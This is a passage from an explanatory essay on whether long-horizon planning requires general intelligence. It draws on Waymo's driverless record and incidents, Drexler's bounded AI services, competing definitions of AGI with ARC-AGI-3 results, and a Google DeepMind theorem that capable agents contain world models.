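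The cars are also safer than human drivers on the streets where the two can be compared. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. The human figures leave out freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

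These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study also found an advantage over human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 was 68% below the human rate. It was 76% below in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small.

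Waymo's cars get their world model from the company's engineers and its recorded driving. They drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Quartz (2026) reported that analysts raised this limitation about the safety figures. No car yet built can drive itself everywhere in all conditions.

Waymo's plans are short. A route takes minutes or perhaps an hour, and most decisions in traffic concern the next few seconds. Early choices seldom limit later ones, since a car that misses a turn finds another route and loses only a few minutes. So Waymo is good evidence that a domain-bound system can cope with a messy setting, but it provides little evidence about long plans. DART's plans were long, but people handled the politics and carried them out. None of these five systems ran a long, messy project by itself.

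### What the cars do when they are unsure

When a Waymo car can't work out what to do, it can slow down, stop or pull over. Engineers call a safe stop of this kind a "minimal risk condition". Most businesses can't pause like this when they run into a problem.

A Waymo car can also get advice from a person. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explained that a car sends a question to its remote staff when a situation is ambiguous, and an agent answers within seconds, for instance by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The staff don't watch the cars or drive them. The car keeps driving in the meantime, usually resolves the question before the answer arrives, and can reject the advice. One car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. If a car loses its connection, it looks for a place to pull over.

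It is hard to say how much the cars rely on this help. When Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often staff intervene, all seven refused to disclose it, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But staffing limits how much help the cars can get. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per ride even if every agent were always busy. The cars do nearly all the driving themselves, although a few seconds of help at the right moment can matter a great deal.

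### Scope

A system can be good at one kind of planning without being good at every kind. MuZero planned very well at Go using a network trained only on Go, and a Waymo car can merge into heavy traffic but can't organise an event. Human experts often show a milder form of this specialisation. The AI researcher François Chollet has based a definition of intelligence on the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones.

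People who link planning to general intelligence reply that these machines only seem to plan without it, because their designers did the general thinking in advance. Somebody at NASA had to imagine a thruster stuck shut before Remote Agent could deal with one. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and engineers spent eleven years thinking about roads before the public could ride in a car without a driver.

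Designing Remote Agent did take general intelligence, but the original claim was about what the system itself must be able to do once it is running. If a planner needed general intelligence because its designers used it, a thermostat would need it too. After launch, Remote Agent had only the model its engineers had given it.

The reply is more persuasive as a point about effort. Designers can prepare a machine only for what they foresee, so a longer and more varied job takes more preparation, and at some point it may be easier to build a machine that can think for itself. Learning from practice reduces the preparation, as it did for MuZero, but the machine needs a way to practice. OpenAI Five could play the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota because a game is easy to restart after a defeat, whereas nobody can open a million cheese shops and let most of them fail. Simulating the shops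 would require someone to write the simulated landlords and customers, which again calls for a broad understanding of people. So we should expect domain-bound planners to appear first in domains where practice is easy to get or the rules are stable, and late, if at all, in domains where each attempt takes a year.

### Boundaries

Engineers can also make the domain easier. With shipping containers, a crane only has to lift standard boxes instead of sacks, barrels and pianos. Where the law makes drivers stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, they only have to see that the lights are on, which is much easier than judging whether a child is about to run out. Waymo's service is also limited by design. The industry classes its cars as Level 4, which means that they do all the driving without human help, but only in certain areas or conditions.

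The same approach could work for the cheese shop. A franchise company could provide a standard lease, three approved suppliers, a fixed range of cheeses and a manual for broken fridges. If most surprises never reach the shop, the planner inside it needs to understand much less.

Boundaries can't exclude every rare event, though, and a large fleet will meet such events often. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would wait about 77 years, on average, for an event that happens once in a million miles. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so the fleet would meet such an event about four times a week.

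It can be hard to recognise that something has crossed the boundary. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times. The company changed its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, partly for this fault and partly because cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In late November the freeway problem still had no final fix, and the cars were staying off freeways, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

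This episode supports both sides. Waymo responded by making the domain smaller, and the taxis kept working on ordinary streets, which largely fits the boundary argument. But a road crew can move a boundary overnight with a row of cones, and the cars didn't reliably handle that. People noticed the mistakes, judged them serious and decided where the cars should stop going. So people do some of the general thinking while the system is running, not only in advance.

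A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 revealed a different weakness. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights, which the cars treat as four-way stops, and the cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed, and so many cars did this at once that the answers came late. Taxis froze and caused traffic jams, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported. A small staff can look after thousands of cars only if few of them need help at the same time.

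Each taxi had a procedure for a dark traffic signal, but some of the stuck taxis that evening were blocking others, so the problem concerned the fleet. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, Stanford's law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if the cars and their remote helpers treat each car as independent.

### Delegation

According to the embedding argument, almost any task can turn up as a step in some plan. But a planner can delegate many of those tasks. The cheese shop's manager doesn't need to know how to repair a fridge or defend a lawsuit if the shop can pay a technician and a solicitor. Human managers delegate like this all the time, and people still regard what they do as planning.

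One reply is that a car that phones a person for help relies on that person's general intelligence. The car and its helpers together are then a generally intelligent system, at least during the call, so the success of the taxis doesn't show that machines can drive without general intelligence. The help takes less than two minutes per ride, but that figure may understate its importance. If the car handles 999 intersections alone and a person handles the one it couldn't, the person may have supplied exactly the ability in dispute.

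What the person contributes therefore matters. Many of Waymo's requests are for simple checks, such as whether a rider has left the car dirty, and a narrow image classifier might do those just as well. Others involve working out an unusual scene. Because the companies refuse to publish figures, outsiders can't tell how common the second kind is, or how much worse the service would be without that help. If the cars just pulled over whenever they met such a scene, the service might stay as safe but become useless.

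A better objection to the delegation argument is that delegating well takes broad knowledge. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows part of the difficulty. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other cars also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

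The car had already done the right thing, and its question was sensible. It then followed a wrong answer despite what its own cameras showed, although Waymo told Senator Markey the following month that its cars can reject advice. Recognising a wrong answer usually takes some of the knowledge that asking for help was meant to make unnecessary. Austin's school district had reported several other incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had issued a recall over the problem in December. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

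Still, some kinds of delegation take more understanding than others. A Waymo car needs very little, because it sends a limited set of questions to one team that the company has already hired and trained. The manager of a cheese shop who gets an odd letter from the council has to see that it matters, decide whether to call a solicitor, an accountant or a plumber, explain the situation, and judge whether the advice is good. A firm could write rules for common cases, such as sending every legal letter to the same solicitor, but those rules would not help with a legal letter that doesn't look like one.

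Delegation therefore reduces the depth of understanding a planner needs in each subject much more than the number of subjects it must recognise. This fits the conclusion of the breadth argument.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, extended these ideas to advanced AI as a whole. His *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that very capable AI could be a large collection of services rather than one agent pursuing long-term goals of its own. Each service would do a bounded task, such as designing a circuit or translating a document. A bounded task has a definite product and limited time and resources, and it ends when the service delivers the product.

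Drexler counts planning among the services. Suppose a city wants a new tram line. One service proposes routes, another estimates costs, a third looks for flaws in the proposals, and a fourth predicts which residents will object. Officials choose a proposal, ask for changes and decide when to start building. The planning could be better than any human team's, and it might cover twenty years, but the planning service's task might take an afternoon, and no single service would spend those twenty years trying to get the tram line built.

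The report also distinguishes what a system knows from what it does. A good translation service needs to know something about chemistry, law and cooking, because people write about all of them, but it uses this knowledge only to translate. So someone who accepts all of the breadth argument could still expect planners that know a great deal and act within one domain.

The subtitle of Drexler's report, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, contains much of the reply to him. He regards the collection of services as generally intelligent as a whole. It includes services that develop new services, so it can take on tasks nobody had prepared it for. His proposal shows how a planner could be a bounded part of a general system, but not how to do open-ended work without generality somewhere in the system.

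Splitting up a long plan also means that someone or something has to coordinate the parts, because they often interfere with one another. If a new sewer moves the tram line by one street, the cost, the objections and the order of construction change, and somebody has to notice that the service that estimated the cost needs to run again. Under Drexler's approach, that job could go to officials, who are generally intelligent, or to a coordinating service, which would need to understand how all the parts fit together. The coordinator could be quite simple for a small renovation, but a project in which anything may affect anything else brings back the problem of relevance.

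Customers might not want bounded services, either. An agent that keeps going without asking for approval saves its owner time. Many of the products that Sequoia listed in January 2026, such as agents for law and recruiting, look like Drexler's services because each is sold for one kind of work. But companies mostly build such products on general language models, which can do far more than that work.

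### Two problems once called AI-complete

Machines can now do much of what people had in mind when they called driving and language understanding AI-complete. Specialised systems do the driving. Waymo spent years working only on driving, and its cars have sensors, maps and software made for roads. Language understanding came instead from large language models, the most general systems yet built. The same models that can translate a contract or discuss a poem can also write software and prove theorems, and their makers didn't have to build a separate system for each.

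The label was a fair indication of how hard the two problems were, since both went unsolved through decades of work, but it was little help in predicting what kind of machine would solve them. The people who used it were roughly right that a machine that fully solved language would also have many other abilities. They were wrong about driving, at least on mapped city streets.

One explanation for the difference is that driving requires a narrower range of knowledge and responses than the Turing test. A Turing test can include any question a person can put into words, which is why Yampolskiy could easily show that it is AI-complete by his definition. Driving also involves a great variety of problems, but the response is always some combination of steering, accelerating and braking, and stopping is often acceptable. A self-driving system has to identify a mattress on the road as an obstacle,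 but it doesn't have to work out who dropped it.

The comparison changes if we look at bounded versions of both problems. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT could solve algebra problems written in simple English without any general understanding of language. Narrow programs could handle small parts of language, just as Waymo's cars can handle some of the world's roads. The difference may be partly commercial. A taxi that works only in 14 cities can still carry millions of passengers, whereas a program that understands only algebra problems is of little use for talking about anything else. Driving anywhere, in any conditions, remains unsolved, and people who always meant that by "driving" can still call it AI-complete.

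The two approaches may also be converging. Waymo has described training one part of its driving system with Gemini, Google's general model, so that the cars can use broad knowledge of the world in rare situations. This suggests that general knowledge helps with the unusual cases that specialised training covers badly, though it doesn't make the cars generally intelligent.

Driving and language are too few cases to predict how planning will go. Planning resembles driving when the goals are fixed, the possible actions are few and stopping is safe, and it resembles language when anyone may set the system any goal. Running a shop for a year is somewhere in between, and the shop often can't safely stop, because rent is still due and stock spoils.

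## The case that the answer depends on the definition of general intelligence

Some people think the dispute over whether long-horizon planning amounts to general intelligence is largely about what "general intelligence" means. Sequoia defines AGI as the ability to figure things out, which is too loose to settle much. Researchers have proposed more precise definitions, but a system can meet one and fail another, so anyone asking the question has to say which definition they mean.

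Two imagined systems show how much the definitions differ. The open-ended planner can work on almost any goal for a year about as well as a competent professional. It has no body and can't process sound, so it hires people or uses other programs for whatever it can't do itself. The shop planner runs cheese shops better than any human manager, year after year, but can do nothing else. It can read a lease but not a novel, and it loses at noughts and crosses. Anyone persuaded by the breadth and relevance arguments may doubt that the shop planner could exist, but the definitions only determine whether it would count as generally intelligent if it did.

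### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what experts' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, anything that chooses its next action based on what it has seen and done so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1. *E* is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^−K(μ).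 The agent's "universal intelligence", Υ, is the sum (Σ) of its expected reward in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight.

The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way. Another problem, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is practical. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so Υ can only be approximated.

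Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very little intelligence by this measure, because chess is just one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue does badly in all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards, which can at least exploit simple patterns in many environments. The shop planner would score very low for the same reason.

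Planning ahead raises an agent's score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down afterwards. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. Legg and Hutter left a fixed planning horizon out of the formula because for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. A very high score therefore requires long-horizon planning, at least in simple environments, but doing such planning in one environment isn't enough to produce a high score.

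It therefore matters whether the real world is one environment or many. Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment, because rewards come from the environment. The real world with rewards for selling cheese is thus a different environment from the real world with rewards for counting bats. The open-ended planner does well in a huge number of such environments, whereas the shop planner does well only in those that reward running cheese shops.

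Even so, all these environments together hardly affect the score, because any program that describes one of them has to describe the real world. Even if the laws of physics fitted on a page, the program would also have to pick out one town on Earth. Suppose, very optimistically, that all this takes only 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 typed characters. Environments that differ only in their goals divide the weight of that world between them, so all real-world environments together weigh roughly 2^−1000, or one part in 10^301. Nearly all of the open-ended planner's score comes from tiny artificial worlds. It should do well there, since anyone can give it a simple game as a goal, although those worlds contain no people it could hire.

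### Learning quickly

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without regard to how an agent came by its abilities. By their definition, an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. They also left out computing power, arguing that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

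François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes nearly the opposite view and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), this is because developers can make a system highly skilled by giving it enough training data, so a high level of skill doesn't show that the system can reason generally. Suppose two systems run equally profitable cheese shops. One practised in ten million simulated shops, while the other read two books and spent a month behind a counter. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the second is much more intelligent.

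The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The shop planner doesn't meet this definition because it can't acquire other skills. The open-ended planner may meet it, but completing a year-long study of bats wouldn't be enough to show that. We would also need to know how many similar studies it had practised on, and whether it learned to identify the bats itself or hired a zoologist to do it.

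The foundation tests this kind of learning with small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, which the designers tried to make unlike existing games and unlike one another. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation kept a game only if at least two out of ten members of the public could finish it the first time they saw it. Most games take a person only a few minutes.

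To score an AI system on a level, the scorers divide the number of actions a fairly good human player needs by the number the system takes, then square the result. If the human needs 10 actions and the system takes 100, the system gets 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so the test measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it uses.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best general model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's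 Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. So the same model can match people or fall well short of them, depending on how much of its reasoning it can keep. A year-long project would need far more memory than a short game.

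ARC Prize doesn't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The foundation plans a harder test, due in early 2027, that requires new ideas. The results so far are good evidence that the best models can learn small, unfamiliar worlds with as little experience as people need. They are much weaker evidence about how well the models would run a business for a year, since some business mistakes take months to show.

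### Matching human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. An AGI would score 100%. The abilities are taken from a theory that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to go together.

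The open-ended planner can't process sound, so it can score at most 90%. It could manage a concert hall for a year by hiring people to judge the sound, but the test measures what the system can do by itself. The shop planner does far worse because it can't apply the arithmetic and good memory it needs for its work to the unfamiliar words and patterns in psychologists' tests.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the ten scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A system that did everything perfectly except store long-term memories would also score 90%. By December it would have forgotten what it agreed to in April, which would ruin most year-long plans, whereas the open-ended planner can hire someone to listen. The example is realistic because the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested were very good at tasks that rely on knowledge and very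 poor at storing long-term memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten abilities also leave out acting independently. A system might therefore score 100% by answering test questions without ever having managed a project, so general intelligence under this definition doesn't guarantee long-horizon planning.

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI (Morris et al., 2023) separate performance from generality, which the other definitions tend to combine. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks for which it reaches a given standard. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel,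 2025) reports that AlphaGo is "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on this scale, while the general systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI", the lowest level.

Under Morris and colleagues' definition, the open-ended planner would probably be Competent AGI. Its lack of a body doesn't count against it, because they consider only non-physical tasks. Its inability to process sound doesn't necessarily count against it either, because it only has to reach the standard on most tasks. It does have to be able to learn new skills, which they include among the tasks. The shop planner would be Superhuman Narrow AI.

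The shop planner isn't quite narrow, though. In a table adapted from the levels, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes narrow AI as doing a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. Running a cheese shop involves bargaining, tax, hiring and looking after soft cheese, and its scope is far from clear. That paper adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to having only two categories and proposed five levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). This matters for the planning dispute because a system that runs a messy business falls between narrow and general. With only two categories, someone who sees that the shop planner isn't narrow in the way AlphaGo is may conclude that it must be general.

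### Paid work and working time

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition includes autonomy, it is closer to long-horizon planning than a list of mental abilities is. The shop planner is autonomous, but running a cheese shop is only a tiny part of economically valuable work.

The open-ended planner also fails, since it is only as good as a competent professional and the charter requires AGI to outperform people. If its makers improved it until it outperformed people at everything it can do, the verdict would depend on how we count work. If a large share of paid work is physical, the planner can get that share done only by hiring people, who are then the ones doing the work. "Most" could also refer to jobs, hours or wages. Because the charter refers to "systems", a few thousand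 domain-bound planners might together meet the definition even though none could do another's job.

These ambiguities came up in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) took this as a claim about a historical period, not the result of a measurement. Bauschard judged that the public evidence showed a major advance in what agents could do, but not that they could outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

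Richard Ngo, who had argued to Yudkowsky that understanding and acting come in degrees, later proposed a definition of AGI that also comes in degrees. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A 1-second AGI would beat most experts at answering quick trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures and guessing what happens when someone pushes a string, and a longer *t* would add harder tasks.

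Ngo's definition separates the length of tasks from their range. To count as a *t*-AGI, for any length of time *t*, a system must be good at most kinds of cognitive task that take that long. The shop planner handles work that would take a manager years, but it isn't even a 1-second AGI, because most one-second tasks are unrelated to running a cheese shop.

The open-ended planner is harder to classify. It is about as good as a competent professional over a year, so it won't beat most experts who have a year, but it might well beat experts who have only a day. The definition limits the experts' time but not the system's, and a planner that can take a month and hire twenty specialists will beat almost anyone working alone for a day. Classifying the planner therefore requires deciding whether such a win counts.

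There is also some doubt about how much a longer time horizon adds. People can often split a year's work into tasks that take a day, so a 1-day AGI with a good plan might do most of it. However, splitting up the work well is sometimes the hardest part, especially in research, and it is the part that needs long-horizon planning.

METR noted a similar connection in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An AGI that could do every task human experts can do, with at least a 50% success rate, would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because no such task would be too long for it. But an infinite time horizon on one kind of task doesn't imply general intelligence. The shop planner might succeed at cheese-shop tasks of any length without being able to do anything else.

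### Are people generally intelligent?

Most of these definitions use people as the standard. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the term means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any real system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

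LeCun's view is plausible if "general" means good in every environment a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter had themselves described the brain as quite specialised for processing sensory input, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. If "general" means good at most of the cognitive tasks people care about, people are general almost by definition. LeCun later said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

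Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time, a system can solve many problems by trying one answer after another, which Legg and Hutter point out might not take much intelligence. What people can do within a lifetime is more relevant to planning than what they could learn in principle.

If LeCun is right that nothing is generally intelligent, then neither imagined planner is. But we can still ask whether a machine that runs a shop for a year must have the same range of abilities as a person, because that question doesn't depend on how we define "general".

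### Does the definition matter?

One could object that definitions can't settle what a system can do. The shop planner loses at noughts and crosses whatever we call it, and a bank deciding whether to lend it money should look at its accounts. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, would drop the term "AGI" altogether. She argues it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way earlier AI hadn't been (Toner, 2026).

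Definitions still matter because they determine which evidence counts. Suppose the shop planner has made a profit for ten years. This is evidence of superhuman performance on Google DeepMind's scale, but we can't infer much about the planner's intelligence in Chollet's sense until we know how much practice it had. Chollet would want to see its training records, but they are irrelevant to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

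Researchers already disagree about this with real systems. The ARC Prize Foundation prefers a plain harness because it wants to measure what a model can do without help designed for the test. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one, but 0% on another game either way. The foundation concluded that special harnesses reflect their designers' cleverness more than the model's generality. OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled its own scores on the benchmark, and pointed out that commercial developers normally fit the harness to the model. A company choosing an agent may care more about how well the agent works with its usual software, while someone testing for general intelligence has to decide how much of that software counts as part of the system.

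Choosing a definition doesn't settle the whole dispute, however. The open-ended planner is generally intelligent under some of the definitions, but the shop planner isn't under any of them. So when people disagree about whether running a shop requires general intelligence, they disagree at least partly about whether anyone could build the shop planner, or whether any machine that could run the shop could also do many other things.

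| Definition | Open-ended planner | Shop planner |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | High score, if it also does well in simple artificial worlds | Very low score |
| Chollet | General, if it learns new work with as little practice as people need | Not general |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Falls short, at 90% or less | Falls far short |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI | Superhuman Narrow AI |
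| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI, because it only equals professionals | Not AGI |
| Ngo | Perhaps a 1-day AGI, but not a 1-year AGI | Not a *t*-AGI for any *t* |

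## What a long-horizon planner must know about its environment

The cheese shop example showed that real-world planning draws on many subjects, but not how detailed a planner's knowledge of them has to be. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved a theorem about this. If a planner is good enough at achieving goals that take many steps, an outsider can work out how its environment behaves just from the choices it makes. The planner's way of choosing must then contain that information, however its makers built or trained it.

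This theorem only partly supports the view that planning requires general intelligence, because "environment" and "long" have special meanings in it.

### The maintenance robot

The paper's example is a maintenance robot that has to deal with a faulty machine. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as the robot standing at the machine with the cover off. An action is something the robot can do, such as turning a screw. A transition probability, *P*, is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If turning a stiff screw frees it half the time, *P* for that transition is 0.5. The environment consists of all the states, actions and transition probabilities. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities, and the question is how accurate a planner's estimates must be.

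The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put simple ones in a fixed order, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, the robot can either repair the machine, which takes a series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals the robot must achieve in order, or the number in the longest sequence if there is a choice. If the repair has twelve steps, the goal has depth 12, even though reporting the fault would take only one.

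The failure rate, δ, compares the robot with the best possible robot in the same environment. Suppose the repair is difficult and engineers are hard to find, so even the best possible robot deals with the fault only 80% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must then deal with it at least 72% of the time (90% of 80%), and one with a failure rate of 0.9 at least 8% of the time.

Theorem 1 is about an agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than 1. From the agent's choices, an outsider can calculate an estimate, P̂, of any transition probability, and the error is limited:

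$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

### How the choices reveal the model

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the stiff screw comes free. The robot must press a green or a red button, then turn the screw 50 times, returning to the same starting state before each attempt. If it pressed green, it achieves its goal when the screw comes free at most 20 times, and if it pressed red, when the screw comes free more than 20 times.

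If the true chance is 0.5, the screw has about a 90% chance of coming free more than 20 times, so the best robot presses red. The outsider then offers the same bet with other thresholds. As the threshold rises, the best robot switches from red to green at 25, and 25 divided by 50 gives the estimate of 0.5. The outsider doesn't need to see the robot turn any screws, because the button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces the whole model. The goal has a depth of 101, because each of the 50 attempts involves two sub-goals and pressing the button adds one more.

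A worse robot may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can bet on a result only if that result has at least a 47% chance. With a failure rate of 0.9, the result needs only a 9% chance. That threshold allows large errors over 50 attempts but only small ones over 5,000. The chance that the screw comes free fewer than 2,450 times in 5,000 attempts is about 8%, so even a robot with a failure rate of 0.9 can't bet on it.

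The table shows the largest error the theorem allows when *P* is 0.5.

| Failure rate | Depth 101 (50 attempts) | Depth 10,001 (5,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 |

Making the goals a hundred times deeper reduces the error in the agent's model by a factor of ten. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one needs goals about nine times as deep to guarantee the same accuracy as a robot that succeeds nine-tenths as often. So an agent that pursues deep enough goals must have an accurate model even if it usually fails, and failing at most long tasks doesn't show that an agent knows little about its environment.

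The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. Suppose an event happens one time in 1,000. With goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the estimated probability can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true value, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of the true value would require goals of depth about 222,000. Long ventures often fail because of rare surprises, and an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing much about them.

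### Agents that only react

The result depends on the agent planning more than one step ahead. Theorem 2 shows that when every goal must be met at the very next step, even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. Suppose the robot has to choose the button more likely to restart the machine at once. It needs to know which button is better, but it makes the same choice whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%.

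The two theorems help assess a well-known argument against world models. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. For example, a robot that needs to know where a wall is can look at it. According to Richens and colleagues, Brooks thought that agents could produce all intelligent behavior by sensing and acting in a continuous loop, without learning explicit representations of the world.

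Theorem 1 doesn't rule out such agents, because it doesn't require an explicit representation. It implies that if one of them could handle deep goals, its reactions would contain as much information as a model. Brooks could accept this and still be right about how to build robots. But one practical reason for avoiding models is that learning how a complicated world works is very hard, and the theorem undermines that reason because an agent that can handle deep goals has had to learn this anyway.

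In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their result, the good regulator theorem, is often quoted as proof of something similar. It has been cited more than 1,700 times, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people disagree about whether it proves the claim in the title. Richens and colleagues think it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible will follow a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. Conant and Ashby count the rule itself as a model, but the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. If leaving a heater on all day were the best way to keep a room at a steady temperature, the heater would count as a model of the room. Theorem 1 shows much more, because its model has to predict what the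 environment will do.

### The experiment

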